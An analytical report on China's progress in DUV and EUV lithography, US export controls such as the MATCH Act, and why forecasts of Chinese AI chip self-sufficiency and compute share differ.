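How fine a pattern a machine can print depends mainly on the wavelength of its light. The narrowest line it can repeat across a chip is about k × λ/NA, where λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how widely the light converges on the wafer, and k depends on the process but cannot fall below 0.25. DUV machines for advanced chips use 193 nm light. Immersion DUV machines add a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35 and lowers the limit to about 36 nm. Today's EUV machines use 13.5 nm light and typically have an NA of 0.33, so their limit is about 10 nm.

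A DUV factory can print a pattern finer than a single exposure allows by splitting it between exposures, for example by printing every other line and then filling in the gaps. With this technique, called multipatterning, a machine that prints 28nm-class chips in single exposures can also make 7nm-class chips, according to TrendForce (2026). Each extra exposure usually needs its own coating and etching steps, which take up machines and keep the wafer in the factory longer. The exposures must also line up to within a few nanometres, or the finished lines may touch or break. If each of 30 extra exposures ruined just 1% of the dies, 26% would be lost in total. Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that EUV needs fewer steps for the same pattern, which leaves fewer chances for error.

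Suppose an immersion machine makes 3,000 exposures a day and a 7nm wafer needs 60 of them, so the machine can support 50 wafers a day. If EUV machines handled the hardest layers and left only 30 immersion exposures per wafer, it could support 100. Yields are also lower without EUV, about 40% compared with the usual 80%, according to the Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (December 2026). With half as many wafers and half the yield, a Chinese factory would get a quarter as many working dies from each immersion machine as a factory with EUV.

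SMIC has tried to make 5nm chips with DUV machines but has apparently not reached a viable yield, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026). David Dai of the broker Bernstein told the Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with their present tools. Huawei hopes to compensate with a design technique called "Logic Folding", which shortens signal paths and packs transistors more tightly. The company expects to match the density of a 1.4nm process by 2031, according to the Russian article *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). Even at that density, output would depend on how many of the chips worked. Electron beams can also draw very fine patterns, but according to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, drawing them point by point is too slow for mass production.

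### The prototype in Shenzhen

An EUV machine makes its light by firing lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, which turns the tin into plasma at about 200,000°C. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Even a very good mirror absorbs about 30% of the light, and less than 3% is left after ten reflections, so the machine needs a powerful light source and nearly perfect mirrors. If one of these mirrors were the size of the Earth, its largest bump would be the size of a toy car, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. The German company Zeiss is ASML's only supplier of some of these mirrors.

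Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team including former ASML engineers had finished a prototype EUV machine in a secret laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. As of December 2025, it generated EUV light but had not made a working chip, mainly because the team could not obtain optics as good as Zeiss's. The team used parts from old ASML machines and restricted components from Nikon and Canon, and bought some parts through intermediaries to hide who the customer was. About 100 recent graduates were taking apart and reassembling components to learn how to copy them.

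The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Neither date refers to mass production. In October 2026, Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф*.

Other news from late 2026 concerns light sources, only one part of the machine. The startup Langdao Silex exhibited a source with a claimed output of 15 watts but did not switch it on. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares this with the 11 watts that sources in early ASML machines delivered in 2012. Langdao probably measured its power at the plasma, before the losses that ASML's figures include, which would make the true comparison less favourable. ASML's later machines started with 125 to 150 watts, and even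 that was too little for high-volume production. Another startup, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million for a source that its founder says is already good enough to inspect chips for defects, according to *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026).

Korean specialists interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) suspect that such announcements are meant to attract funding and persuade Washington that its controls are futile. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, says that China announced a DUV machine several years ago, but that he has yet to hear of a factory using it in mass production. This is a good reason to discount the startups' claims, but it applies less to the Shenzhen machine, which China kept secret.

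### Is ASML's history a fair guide?

ASML took nearly two decades to go from a working prototype to commercial chips. The table uses dates from Reuters and the AI Futures Project. The last column shows when China would reach 5nm production if its 2025 prototype were at the stage listed in that row and China then progressed at ASML's speed.

| Year | ASML's progress | Years until 5nm production | Equivalent date for China |
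|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | First working prototype | 19 | 2044 |
| 2006 | First demonstration machines | 14 | 2039 |
| 2008 | Last demonstration machines | 12 | 2037 |
| 2010 | First full prototype of a production machine | 10 | 2035 |
| 2017 | First machine for high-volume production | 3 | 2028 |
| 2019 | Chipmakers begin commercial use, at 7nm | 1 | 2026 |
| 2020 | TSMC begins 5nm production | 0 | 2025 |

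Because the Shenzhen machine depends on foreign parts, the AI Futures Project matches it to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, which gives a date of 2037 to 2039. Its other method uses the 23 years between the start of an American-led EUV consortium in 1997 and TSMC's 5nm production in 2020. Adding 23 years to the start of China's effort, in 2015 or 2021, gives 2038 or 2044. According to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), the bank UBS independently places China about where ASML was in 2004 and thinks a Chinese EUV machine is unlikely within a decade.

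China could move faster than ASML did because it knows the design works. For example, it can skip xenon, which ASML tried in its light source before switching to tin. China could also learn from former ASML engineers, who know many things that no patent describes. The Chinese government can pay suppliers to develop parts before there is a market for them, and the third phase of its main chip fund has $48 billion to invest across the industry. Chinese chipmakers might want more than 100 EUV machines a year, whereas ASML's early customers wanted tens.

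But ASML didn't have to create most of its suppliers. It buys from about 5,100 companies, and an EUV machine has more than 100,000 components. Zeiss was a world leader in optics before it worked on EUV, and its EUV subsidiary, partly owned by ASML, now works only for ASML. Chinese companies make less than 1% of the light-sensitive chemicals that China's chipmakers use with older DUV machines, and have barely started on those for EUV. Salvaged parts helped China build one machine quickly, but it can't equip a production line with them.

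ASML also had better customers to learn from. TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in the company and tested its machines during more than a decade of unprofitable development. SMIC has less experience, and its low yields would make it harder to tell whether a fault came from the lithography machine or another step.

ASML's history may even be too optimistic a guide, since ASML turned EUV into a commercial product while Nikon and Canon, both experienced lithography companies, failed to. Knowing the right design will save China several years of research, but much less of the time needed to make mirrors and keep a machine running reliably. The late 2030s therefore seem a reasonable central estimate for mass production. Reaching it in the early 2030s would require China to solve its optics problem very soon.

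### China's own DUV machines

DUV matters more this decade, and China has made more progress with it. The state-backed company SMEE, founded in 2002, built a prototype 90nm machine in 2011 but sold hardly any machines, because Chinese chipmakers preferred ASML's, which were faster and gave better yields. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023, has since brought in teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of a toolmaker backed by Huawei.

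Aishengna began producing immersion machines in 2026 and planned to make about five that year and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. By the end of July it had delivered the first five, and factories were testing them on 28nm chips, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). News reports called this mass production, which overstates the volume. ASML planned to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026, according to the Ukrainian report BIN.ua's *Конкурент ASML*. The same report says some critical parts of the Chinese machines still come from Japan.

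UBS expects China to make immersion machines in high volume by 2028 to 2031. The AI Futures Project gives a range of 2032 to 2038 for large-scale commercial use of Chinese machines that can make 7nm chips. Both forecasts could be right, because a machine that prints 28nm chips in single exposures may not line up repeated exposures accurately enough for 7nm. ASML had a machine comparable to Yuliangsheng's prototype in 2007 but did not have one suitable for 7nm until 2015, and TSMC began 7nm production in 2018.

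Chinese experts have suggested a similar schedule. The AI Futures Project quotes a target that academics and executives from companies including the toolmaker Naura proposed for the five-year plan ending in 2030. They wanted stable production at 14nm by then, but only a trial line at 7nm with entirely Chinese equipment. Even if China met that target, mass production at 7nm on Chinese machines would come later.

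### Etching, deposition and inspection

A factory that uses multipatterning instead of EUV also needs more machines to deposit thin films, etch them and inspect the result. Chinese companies are much stronger in etching, deposition and cleaning than in lithography. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of all chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. According to TrendForce, Goldman Sachs puts Chinese spending on factory equipment at about $44 billion in 2026, so local suppliers would receive at least $11 billion. The memory company YMTC bought about half its equipment from American suppliers before the US restricted it in 2022, and is now moving towards factories with mostly Chinese tools.

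The national share hides large differences between types of machine. In Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*, a supply chain executive called Chinese lithography "still a blank spot". Existing controls also cover the most advanced machines for etching, deposition and inspection, so even if China built a working EUV machine, its factories might still lack the other tools needed to make 5nm chips with it.

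### Imported machines and foreign servicing

China will depend on the lithography machines it has imported until its own are good enough. It had at least 340 DUV machines by late 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, according to an estimate in the Hindustan Times. The Netherlands requires licences for ASML's best immersion machines, but ASML can still legally sell many Chinese factories a somewhat older model, the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7nm chips. Chinese companies bought heavily while they could, raising China's share of ASML's equipment sales from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its total sales in 2026.

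China's stock of about 340 immersion machines suggests that it can expand 7nm production for now without importing more DUV machines or making better ones, though the AI Futures Project argues that it can't. In the earlier illustration, one immersion machine supports 50 wafers a day, or 1,500 a month. At that rate, China's current output of less than 20,000 advanced wafers a month would need about 13 machines, and its short-term target of 100,000 would need 67. Even if each machine managed only half as much, 340 would be plenty. Many of them are busy with memory and older chips, some may not be accurate enough for 7nm, and export licences can restrict where a company uses them. Even so, yield and the supply of other tools are probably more immediate limits than the number of lithography machines. But the 2030 target, which means adding 500,000 wafers a month, would take over 330 machines,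 about as many as China now has for all purposes.

The imported machines also need regular maintenance, software updates and spare parts, many of which come from ASML. The MATCH Act, introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, is the main proposal to restrict both sales and servicing. According to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the bill would ban sales to China of all immersion DUV machines and certain etching tools that work at very low temperatures. It would also impose broader restrictions on Huawei, SMIC, CXMT, YMTC and Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry.

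The Senate version of the bill gives allies 150 days to adopt comparable rules, with a possible 90-day extension, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). If diplomacy failed by then, the United States would apply its own controls to foreign companies. The Dutch government and the European Commission oppose the bill.

By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century, but it was not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that negotiators had softened the ban on servicing, so companies could maintain restricted machines with American permission. If the bill became law at the end of December, allies would have until the end of May 2027, or late August with the extension. Chinese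 companies could use those months to stockpile machines and spare parts, as they did with memory before the December 2024 controls.

### Did equipment controls hold SMIC back?

Supporters of equipment controls say they have done more than chip controls to keep SMIC from becoming a large producer of advanced chips. Chinese buyers have a reason to order from SMIC when Nvidia's sales are restricted, but equipment controls limit what SMIC can make for them. TSMC began 7nm production with DUV in 2018, moved to EUV for 5nm in 2020, and now makes 2nm chips. SMIC reached 7nm without EUV and has not got much further. People familiar with the Shenzhen project told Reuters that export restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and constrained Huawei's production of advanced chips.

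This argument is strongest for EUV, since ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. It is weaker for DUV, because the controls allowed China to double its stock of machines in under three years. SMIC would probably have trailed TSMC even without the controls, as it is a younger and much smaller company. Its revenue was about $8 billion in 2024, while TSMC's was $122 billion in 2025.

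Critics reply that the controls created customers for Chinese toolmakers. SMEE's history supports this. The state had backed Chinese lithography since 2002, but chipmakers had little reason to test inferior machines while they could buy ASML's. SMIC began testing a Yuliangsheng machine in September 2025, after controls had limited its access to new foreign ones. Such tests give toolmakers the data from real wafers that they need to improve their machines. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese development further. He is probably right, though he has a commercial interest in saying so.

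Even so, the controls would take effect years before the replacements arrive. Suppose the MATCH Act stopped DUV imports in 2027 and brought Chinese 7nm machines forward by three years, from 2035 to 2032. China would still go about five years without new machines suitable for advanced chips. The sales ban might reduce output only slightly at first, because China already has a large stock of machines. Refusing permission to service those machines would have a faster effect, since it could reduce their output.

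But a refusal could help Aishengna. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran quoted by the Hindustan Times, expects the company would take over the stranded machines, hire ASML's local staff, and study the hardware and its data.

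## What dates do forecasters give, and why do they differ?

Chinese designers will probably supply most of the AI chips that Chinese companies buy well before 2030, and by one count they already do. But none of the forecasters below says when China will match American output of AI compute, and in the most detailed model, Huawei falls further behind Nvidia through 2027. Both kinds of forecast can be true, because the first measures Chinese designers' share of Chinese spending on AI chips and the second compares Chinese production with American production.

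The most detailed model is in McGuire's *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The investment bank Morgan Stanley has published several editions of its forecast for Chinese self-sufficiency. Wallstreetcn's *Where are the opportunities for AI GPUs in China* (2025) and VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tự chủ 76% chip GPU AI sau 4 năm* each report one edition, and *China's AI Accelerators*, by the bank's analysts Chan, Yu and colleagues, gives the highest figure. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* (2026) gives a separate date for each part of the supply chain. Oxford Economics' *Roadblocks to China’s chip self-sufficiency dream* (2025) covers every kind of chip, while TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) covers only the most capable AI chips sold in China.

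| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Threshold meant | Year given | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder | 2025 | 70% self-sufficiency across the chip industry | 2028 | Target |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive | Mid-2025 | China "very, very close" to the US | Already | None stated |
| Blablová and Rahman | July 2025 | End of China's substantial disadvantage in scaling AI | 2030 at the earliest | Trends in chip performance, judgement about bottlenecks |
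| Oxford Economics | August 2025 | Full self-sufficiency, including machines and materials | Not "any time soon" | Judgement about technical hurdles |
| McGuire | December 2025 | Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's | 1% to 2% in 2027 | Company roadmaps multiplied by production estimates |
| Morgan Stanley, in Wallstreetcn | December 2025 | 50% of China's AI chip market | 2027 | Supply and demand model |
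| Morgan Stanley, in VnEconomy | Early 2026 | 76% of the same market | 2030 | Supply and demand model |
| Chan and colleagues | April 2026 | 86% of the same market | 2030 | Supply and demand model |
| Futurum | May 2026 | US controls no longer limit Chinese AI | 2028 for chips, up to 2030 for software | Revenue trends for each component |
| TrendForce | August 2026 | Nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market | 2026 | Supply chain checks |

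### McGuire's production model

McGuire multiplies the performance of each company's chips by the number it makes. He takes performance from the roadmaps that Nvidia published in March 2025 and Huawei published in September 2025, which both run to 2028. By his measure, the best American chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best at the end of 2025 and will be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Huawei plans no chip better than Nvidia's H200 until the Ascend 960, due in the last quarter of 2027.

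McGuire's measure is total processing performance (TPP), which US export rules also use. It multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so using shorter numbers doesn't by itself raise a chip's score. A 910C scores about 12,000 (752 × 16). Nvidia's B300 scores 40,000 at 16 bits, or 3.3 times as much, and 54,000 at 4 bits, or 4.5 times as much. McGuire's factor of five seems to be based on 4-bit speeds, although he writes that his analysis leaves out the benefits of 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic.

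He puts Nvidia's 2025 volume at 4.5 million AI chips, the midpoint of the 4 to 5 million that Huang said the company would make. He then assumes output grows 50% a year, which he considers conservative because it doubled in 2025. He also assumes that each new Nvidia chip makes up 20% of production in its first year and 80% in its second. For Huawei, his median case starts from the top of the range in press reports, and his high case doubles every number.

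| Year | Nvidia chips | Huawei chips, median case | Huawei chips, high case | Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5 million | 400,000 | 800,000 | Under 3% (median), 5% (high) |
| 2026 | 6.75 million | 1 million | 2 million | About 2% (median), 4% (high) |
| 2027 | 10.1 million | 2 million | 4 million | 1% (median), 2% (high) |

In both cases, Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, but its compute grows only 3.3-fold because it switches to a less powerful chip. McGuire assumes Huawei makes 910Cs in 2025, an even mix of 910Cs and 950s in 2026, and only 950s in 2027. A 950 has about two-thirds of the total processing performance (TPP) of a 910C.

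Nvidia's compute grows much faster. McGuire also calculates that 3 million H200s would equal about 9% of Nvidia's compute in 2026, and that 4.5 million would equal about 3% in 2027. These figures imply that Nvidia's total grows about 4.5-fold in a year, or at least 3.6-fold after allowing for rounding. Since the number of chips grows only by half, the average chip has to become about three times as powerful. By comparison, Epoch AI's count of all newly sold AI compute, which uses 8-bit speeds, has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If Nvidia's compute also grew 2.5-fold in 2027, Huawei's share in the high case would fall from 4% to 2.6% instead of 2%. The 4-bit measure therefore exaggerates the decline, but Huawei's share falls either way.

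McGuire also compares how many systems Huawei and Nvidia will make, but this greatly overstates the gap because an Nvidia rack holds 72 chips and Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPod holds 8,192. He expects Huawei to make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 of the newer SuperPods by 2027, while Nvidia makes almost 300,000 racks.

McGuire compares only Nvidia and Huawei, and argues that including other chip designers would widen the American lead. He estimates that Google's chips had 34% as much compute as Nvidia's in 2025, and that 300,000 Cambricon chips would have had 12% as much as Huawei's. This understates the other Chinese designers. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* gives TrendForce's figures for shipments in China in 2025: 812,000 from Huawei, 265,000 from Alibaba's T-Head, 116,000 each from Cambricon and Baidu's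 Kunlunxin, and smaller numbers from several others. At the chip speeds that Chan and colleagues list, Huawei's five main Chinese rivals with published speeds together had about a third of Huawei's compute. Including these rivals and Google would leave the ratio of American to Chinese compute almost unchanged, but adding Amazon and AMD as well would widen the American lead.

### How the model has held up

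McGuire's median case for 2025 was much too low. Huawei's 812,000 chips were twice his 400,000 and slightly more than his high case, though their combined compute was about 9% below that case because some were older 910Bs. He described his high case as double the highest public estimates, but SemiAnalysis had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier. McGuire cites the firm but says it expected only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, which is close to its forecast for 2026.

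His median case for 2026 looks better. He expected 1 million chips, and Huawei's revenue and first-half shipments suggest 0.9 to 1.1 million. The median case equals about 630,000 H100-equivalents of compute, and the high case equals 1.27 million. Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 falls between them. Epoch AI also expects Nvidia to make about four times as many chips as Huawei. That implies 4.6 to 7 million Nvidia chips, depending on Huawei's mix of chips, so McGuire's 6.75 million is plausible.

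His forecast for 2026 came close partly because he underestimated Huawei's starting output and overestimated its growth. In his median case, output grew by 150% that year, but actual shipments grew by something like a quarter. At that rate, Huawei would make about 1.25 million chips in 2027, well short of his 2 million. Growth could speed up again, however, because Huawei began to run out of TSMC dies and foreign memory in 2026. Further expansion now depends on SMIC and CXMT, whose output is growing from a low level.

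### What Morgan Stanley means by self-sufficiency

Morgan Stanley used to be more pessimistic. Zafar, in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, reported that the bank had halved its revenue forecast for Chinese AI chips because of SMIC's poor yields. At the time, the bank expected SMIC to make at most 18,000 AI chip wafers a month by 2027. By December 2025 it was raising its forecasts, and Wallstreetcn reported that the bank expected Chinese AI chip revenue of 180 billion yuan in 2027, up from its previous estimate of 136 billion. The forecast for 2030 rose from 76% to 86% within a few months.

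The bank's forecast for the factories changed much less. VnEconomy reports that the bank expects 20,000 wafers a month at 12nm or better in 2027, hardly more than in the pessimistic edition, then 42,000 in 2028 and 50,000 in 2030. More of the optimism comes from demand. The bank's analysts expect Chinese companies to spend more on running AI models (inference), and they think Chinese chips are good enough for it.

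Figures in VnEconomy's article imply that the bank calculates self-sufficiency as a share of money spent, regardless of the chips' performance. The article gives two sizes for China's AI chip market in 2030, $51 billion and $67 billion. The smaller is 76% of the larger, so it is almost certainly sales by Chinese designers, with $67 billion as the whole market, a total GMT8 Press also gives. The series that reaches $51 billion starts at $6 billion in 2024, which fits a statement in *黃金三年啟動*, a Taiwanese report from 鉅亨網, that sales of Chinese AI chips doubled to $13 billion in 2025.

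It also seems to count chips by who designs them. One of the Chinese companies that Chan and colleagues recommend, Iluvatar, has TSMC make some of its chips within the limits of the export rules. Wallstreetcn reports that Enflame, another Chinese designer, is turning to TSMC for inference chips too. Some official targets could also be met with Chinese-designed chips made in Taiwan. According to TrendForce's *China Accelerates AI Chip Independence Drive, Reportedly Aiming 70% Self-Sufficiency by 2027*, Shanghai wants 70% of its data-centre chips to be domestically designed or produced by 2027.

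聯合新聞網's *美堵 Blackwell 漏洞反成催化劑*, from June 2026, reports that Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of the market's size in 2030 from $67 billion to $91 billion. The bank did so because it had begun to include what Chinese cloud companies spend abroad, and because it expected more purchases by ByteDance and state-owned companies. If Chinese designers sold about $58 billion of chips, they would have 86% of the market under the old forecast but only 63% under the new one.

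Chinese factories could probably make enough logic dies for $58 billion of sales. At $10,000 each, the price Chan and colleagues give for a 910C, that is 5.8 million chips. With two dies per chip, 80 dies per wafer and the 50% yield in the bank's forecast, those chips would take about 24,000 wafers a month. Yields are lower now, at 30% for Huawei's 950PR and 25% for Cambricon's next chip, according to Chan and colleagues. But even at 30%, the chips would take 40,000 wafers a month, fewer than the 50,000 the bank expects.

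Memory is the harder part. At eight stacks each, 5.8 million chips would need 46 million stacks of HBM a year, but SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make only about 2 million stacks in 2026. The bank's analysts expect many inference chips to use slower phone memory (LPDDR) instead, which would let China sell far more of these chips.

Chan and colleagues put Chinese chips about two generations behind American ones and do not claim that China will match American technology. In their model, an H200 generates nearly four times as much text per second as a 910C. Morgan Stanley has a commercial interest in the industry, since it does business with companies it covers. Its *AI in China*, written for a general audience, calls China's path to full self-sufficiency in advanced chipmaking uncertain.

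Ren's similar-sounding figure of 70% by 2028 refers to the chip industry as a whole. Morgan Stanley expects self-sufficiency for chips of all kinds to rise from 24.3% in 2025 to 32% in 2028, according to 鉅亨網, which calls even this the steepest growth in recent years. Reaching 70% would mean nearly tripling the 2025 rate in three years. The target is harder still if Ren meant that Chinese companies should also supply the machines and materials, which Oxford Economics regards as the main obstacles.

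### Why 86% and 2% can both be true

Self-sufficiency divides Chinese output by what Chinese buyers purchase, and compute share divides it by US-designed output. If both are measured in compute, they are related as follows:

compute share = self-sufficiency × (Chinese purchases ÷ US-designed output)

Suppose Chinese companies buy 2 million H100-equivalents in a year, of which 1.72 million come from Chinese designers. Self-sufficiency is 86%. If American designers produce 86 million in the same year, China's compute share is 2%. Now suppose Chinese companies bought another 2 million from Nvidia. Self-sufficiency would fall to 43%, even though Chinese factories made as many chips as before, and the compute share would still be 2%.

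Budgets and shortages keep Chinese purchases low. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese cloud companies to invest $130 billion in 2030 and to spend about 51% of it, or about $66 billion, on AI chips and related infrastructure, according to VnEconomy. That is nearly all of the $67 billion market. McGuire reports that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much as their Chinese competitors in late 2025, and that Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027. He blames the low Chinese spending on the chip shortage. If he is right, the shortage also raises measured self-sufficiency, because companies don't budget for chips they can't get.

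TrendForce's figures suggest that China's self-sufficiency could more than double in 2026 while Chinese companies receive fewer chips. In 2025, according to TrendForce, Chinese designers shipped about 1.6 million of the 4 million AI chips sold in China, or 41%. TrendForce expects their share of the high-end market to reach nearly 90% in 2026, which is above Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2030. But it expects their shipments to grow by only a little over 83%, according to Tom's Hardware. If that growth applied to all 1.6 million chips, Chinese designers would ship about 3 million in 2026. For those to be 90% of the market, total sales would have to fall to about 3.3 million.

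The real market may not have shrunk. TrendForce's later forecast of 5 million high-end chips for 2026 suggests growth, and IDC still gave Nvidia 34% of the market in the first half of the year, which leaves at most 66% for Chinese designers. The shares for 2025 are also uncertain, since Bernstein puts Nvidia's at 40% and TrendForce at 55%. Even a rate of 86% would not show that China could meet its own demand, because the calculation leaves out chips that companies wanted but could not buy.

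### Futurum's dates and Huang's warning

Futurum, a research firm that advises technology companies, uses the most ambitious definition. It says China reaches "escape velocity" when further American controls would no longer limit what Chinese AI can do. The firm thinks China already has enough electricity and researchers. It expects memory and computing chips to reach that point in 2027 or 2028, and software between 2028 and 2030. Each date comes 6 to 12 months earlier in its favourable case and 12 to 18 months later in its unfavourable case. These forecasts come from an essay that Futurum's chief technology officer wrote with the help of generative AI.

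The evidence is mostly about revenue. Futurum estimates that Huawei's quarterly sales of AI chips rose from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The later figure looks too high, because it is 63% of the $7.5 billion that Tom's Hardware reported for all of 2025. CXMT's quarterly revenue rose about twentyfold to $3.3 billion, but the company earned most of that from ordinary memory. These figures show that both companies can pay for expansion, but not how much HBM China can make.

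CXMT is already behind Futurum's forecast for memory. Futurum expected it to ship the equivalent of HBM3E in 2026, but by November CXMT was still preparing for limited production. Futurum also expects SMIC to reach a workable 5nm yield by the end of 2027, which SMIC has tried and apparently failed to do with its current machines.

Even if China met every date, it might not satisfy Futurum's definition. Futurum expects that by 2028 Huawei's chips will be within a generation of the Nvidia chips already installed in data centres, which will be older than those Nvidia is selling. Futurum argues that Chinese chips need only be sufficient. This argument has some merit for inference, where Chan and colleagues estimate that the best Chinese chips already cost about the same per unit of text as Nvidia's A100 and H20. But the A100 dates from 2020, and Nvidia designed the H20 for China with reduced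 performance. The controls would still put a Chinese lab at a disadvantage against American labs that use much newer chips.

Futurum relies heavily on Jensen Huang, who said in 2025 that China was "right behind us". He named no chip, quantity or date, so nobody can test the claim properly. It is a fair description of how individual chips had improved. Blablová and Rahman found that American chips were about ten times as fast as Chinese ones in 2018 and three times as fast in 2025. But the claim is far from true of total output. In April 2026 Huang said that Nvidia's chips were still better, but that he expected Chinese factories to advance beyond 7nm.

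Huang also has a large commercial interest in the matter. Blablová and Rahman note that he personally lobbied President Trump to allow sales of the H20, warning that Nvidia would otherwise lose $5.5 billion. Counterpoint Research's *NVIDIA GPUs Fit into China AI Chip Self sufficiency Plan* reports him saying that Nvidia's share of China's advanced AI chip market had fallen from about 95% to zero. Nvidia gains if his warnings persuade Washington to relax the rules, and officials have less reason to block its sales to China if they believe China will soon have equivalent chips anyway. Futurum argues that Huang is credible because he has the most to lose from a Chinese rival, but Nvidia would face that rival whatever he said about it.

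### After 2030

Blablová and Rahman expected China to stay at least one hardware generation behind and at a substantial disadvantage until the end of the decade or later, unless export controls eroded or China solved several technical problems in record time. Among other evidence, they cited 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, over 90% of which developers had trained on Western chips.

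They were more optimistic about memory bandwidth, which had grown by 24% a year in Chinese chips and 13% a year in others. They wrote that if this continued, China's next generation of chips could catch up. But at those rates, China would need about ten years to close the 2.5-fold gap between the B200 and the 910C. The trend also reversed in 2026, when Huawei's best-selling chip had half the bandwidth of the 910C. Blablová and Rahman had warned that controls on HBM might cause this.

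Forecasts for the 2030s depend on whether another decade of investment can lower the barriers, and there are good reasons to think it could. Beijing can support unprofitable toolmakers for longer than most private investors would, and export controls give it a strong reason to. It can also back several technologies at once, such as new EUV light sources and nanoimprint lithography, which stamps a pattern onto the wafer instead of projecting it. Chinese lithography companies' tiny market share is weak evidence against such progress, because a toolmaker sells almost nothing until a factory trusts its machines and may then sell a great deal.

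However, Chinese companies have to catch competitors that are also investing. The trade association SEMI expected China to spend $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, compared with about $70 billion for the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan together. China's spending is large for one country, but SMEE's record shows that state money doesn't guarantee results. SMIC is arguably further behind TSMC than it was ten years ago.

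These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different periods. Someone can believe that investment will put Chinese EUV machines in factories by the late 2030s and still expect a large gap in 2032. New equipment takes years to affect the supply of chips, so a forecast for 2030 depends mostly on machines that China already owns or can still import, while one for 2040 depends on what Chinese toolmakers learn in the meantime.

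### What remains in dispute

McGuire's and Morgan Stanley's forecasts differ mostly because they use different thresholds. Futurum and McGuire disagree about which threshold matters. Futurum thinks China needs enough chips to run useful AI at an acceptable cost, while McGuire thinks a country with a small fraction of American compute will fall behind in developing and selling AI. The forecasters also make different assumptions about growth, policy and what the main bottleneck is.

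| Forecaster | Main bottleneck | Growth | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire | SMIC's 7nm limit | Huawei's chip count rises fivefold in two years, Nvidia's 2.25-fold | Controls on chipmaking machines hold |
| Chan and colleagues | Capacity and yield at Chinese factories | Chinese AI chip market grows 23% a year | Controls on Nvidia's chips persist |
| Futurum | HBM, then software | Recent revenue growth continues | No allied ban on DUV machines |
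| Blablová and Rahman | Chipmaking machines and software | Each bottleneck takes years to remove | Controls do not erode |

A better SMIC process would do little for Huawei if Futurum is right that HBM limits the company's output. If McGuire is right about SMIC, extra HBM would let Huawei make more chips but not much better ones. Evidence from 2026 supports Futurum on the immediate shortage, since memory has driven up the price of Huawei's chips. It supports McGuire for later years, because CXMT could convert more of its existing lines to HBM, whereas SMIC can't buy EUV machines.

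Assumptions about growth make an even larger difference. Measured in computing power, Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's. If Nvidia's output grows 2.5-fold a year, Huawei's would have to grow about 5.6-fold a year to match it by 2030. No forecaster in the table expects growth close to that. China's share could rise if American growth slowed sharply, for example because of an electricity shortage, but China's own output would still have to grow several-fold.

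Policy can push China's self-sufficiency and compute share in opposite directions. Morgan Stanley's 86% self-sufficiency figure depends partly on restrictions that keep Nvidia out of China, so looser controls on chip exports would lower self-sufficiency while raising compute share. Looser controls on chipmaking machines would raise both. Futurum writes that an allied ban on DUV machines and some materials could push its dates beyond 2030. In May 2026 it saw no coalition to enforce such a ban, but lawmakers in Congress have since agreed to attach the MATCH Act to the defence bill, which makes at least the ban on machines more likely.

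Beijing's policy is just as uncertain. McGuire said Beijing was almost certainly refusing Nvidia's H20 as a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Washington then approved the better H200, but eight months later TrendForce still considered it highly uncertain whether any would enter China. Beijing may instead have been protecting its own chip designers all along, which would make high self-sufficiency more likely and worsen China's shortage of compute.

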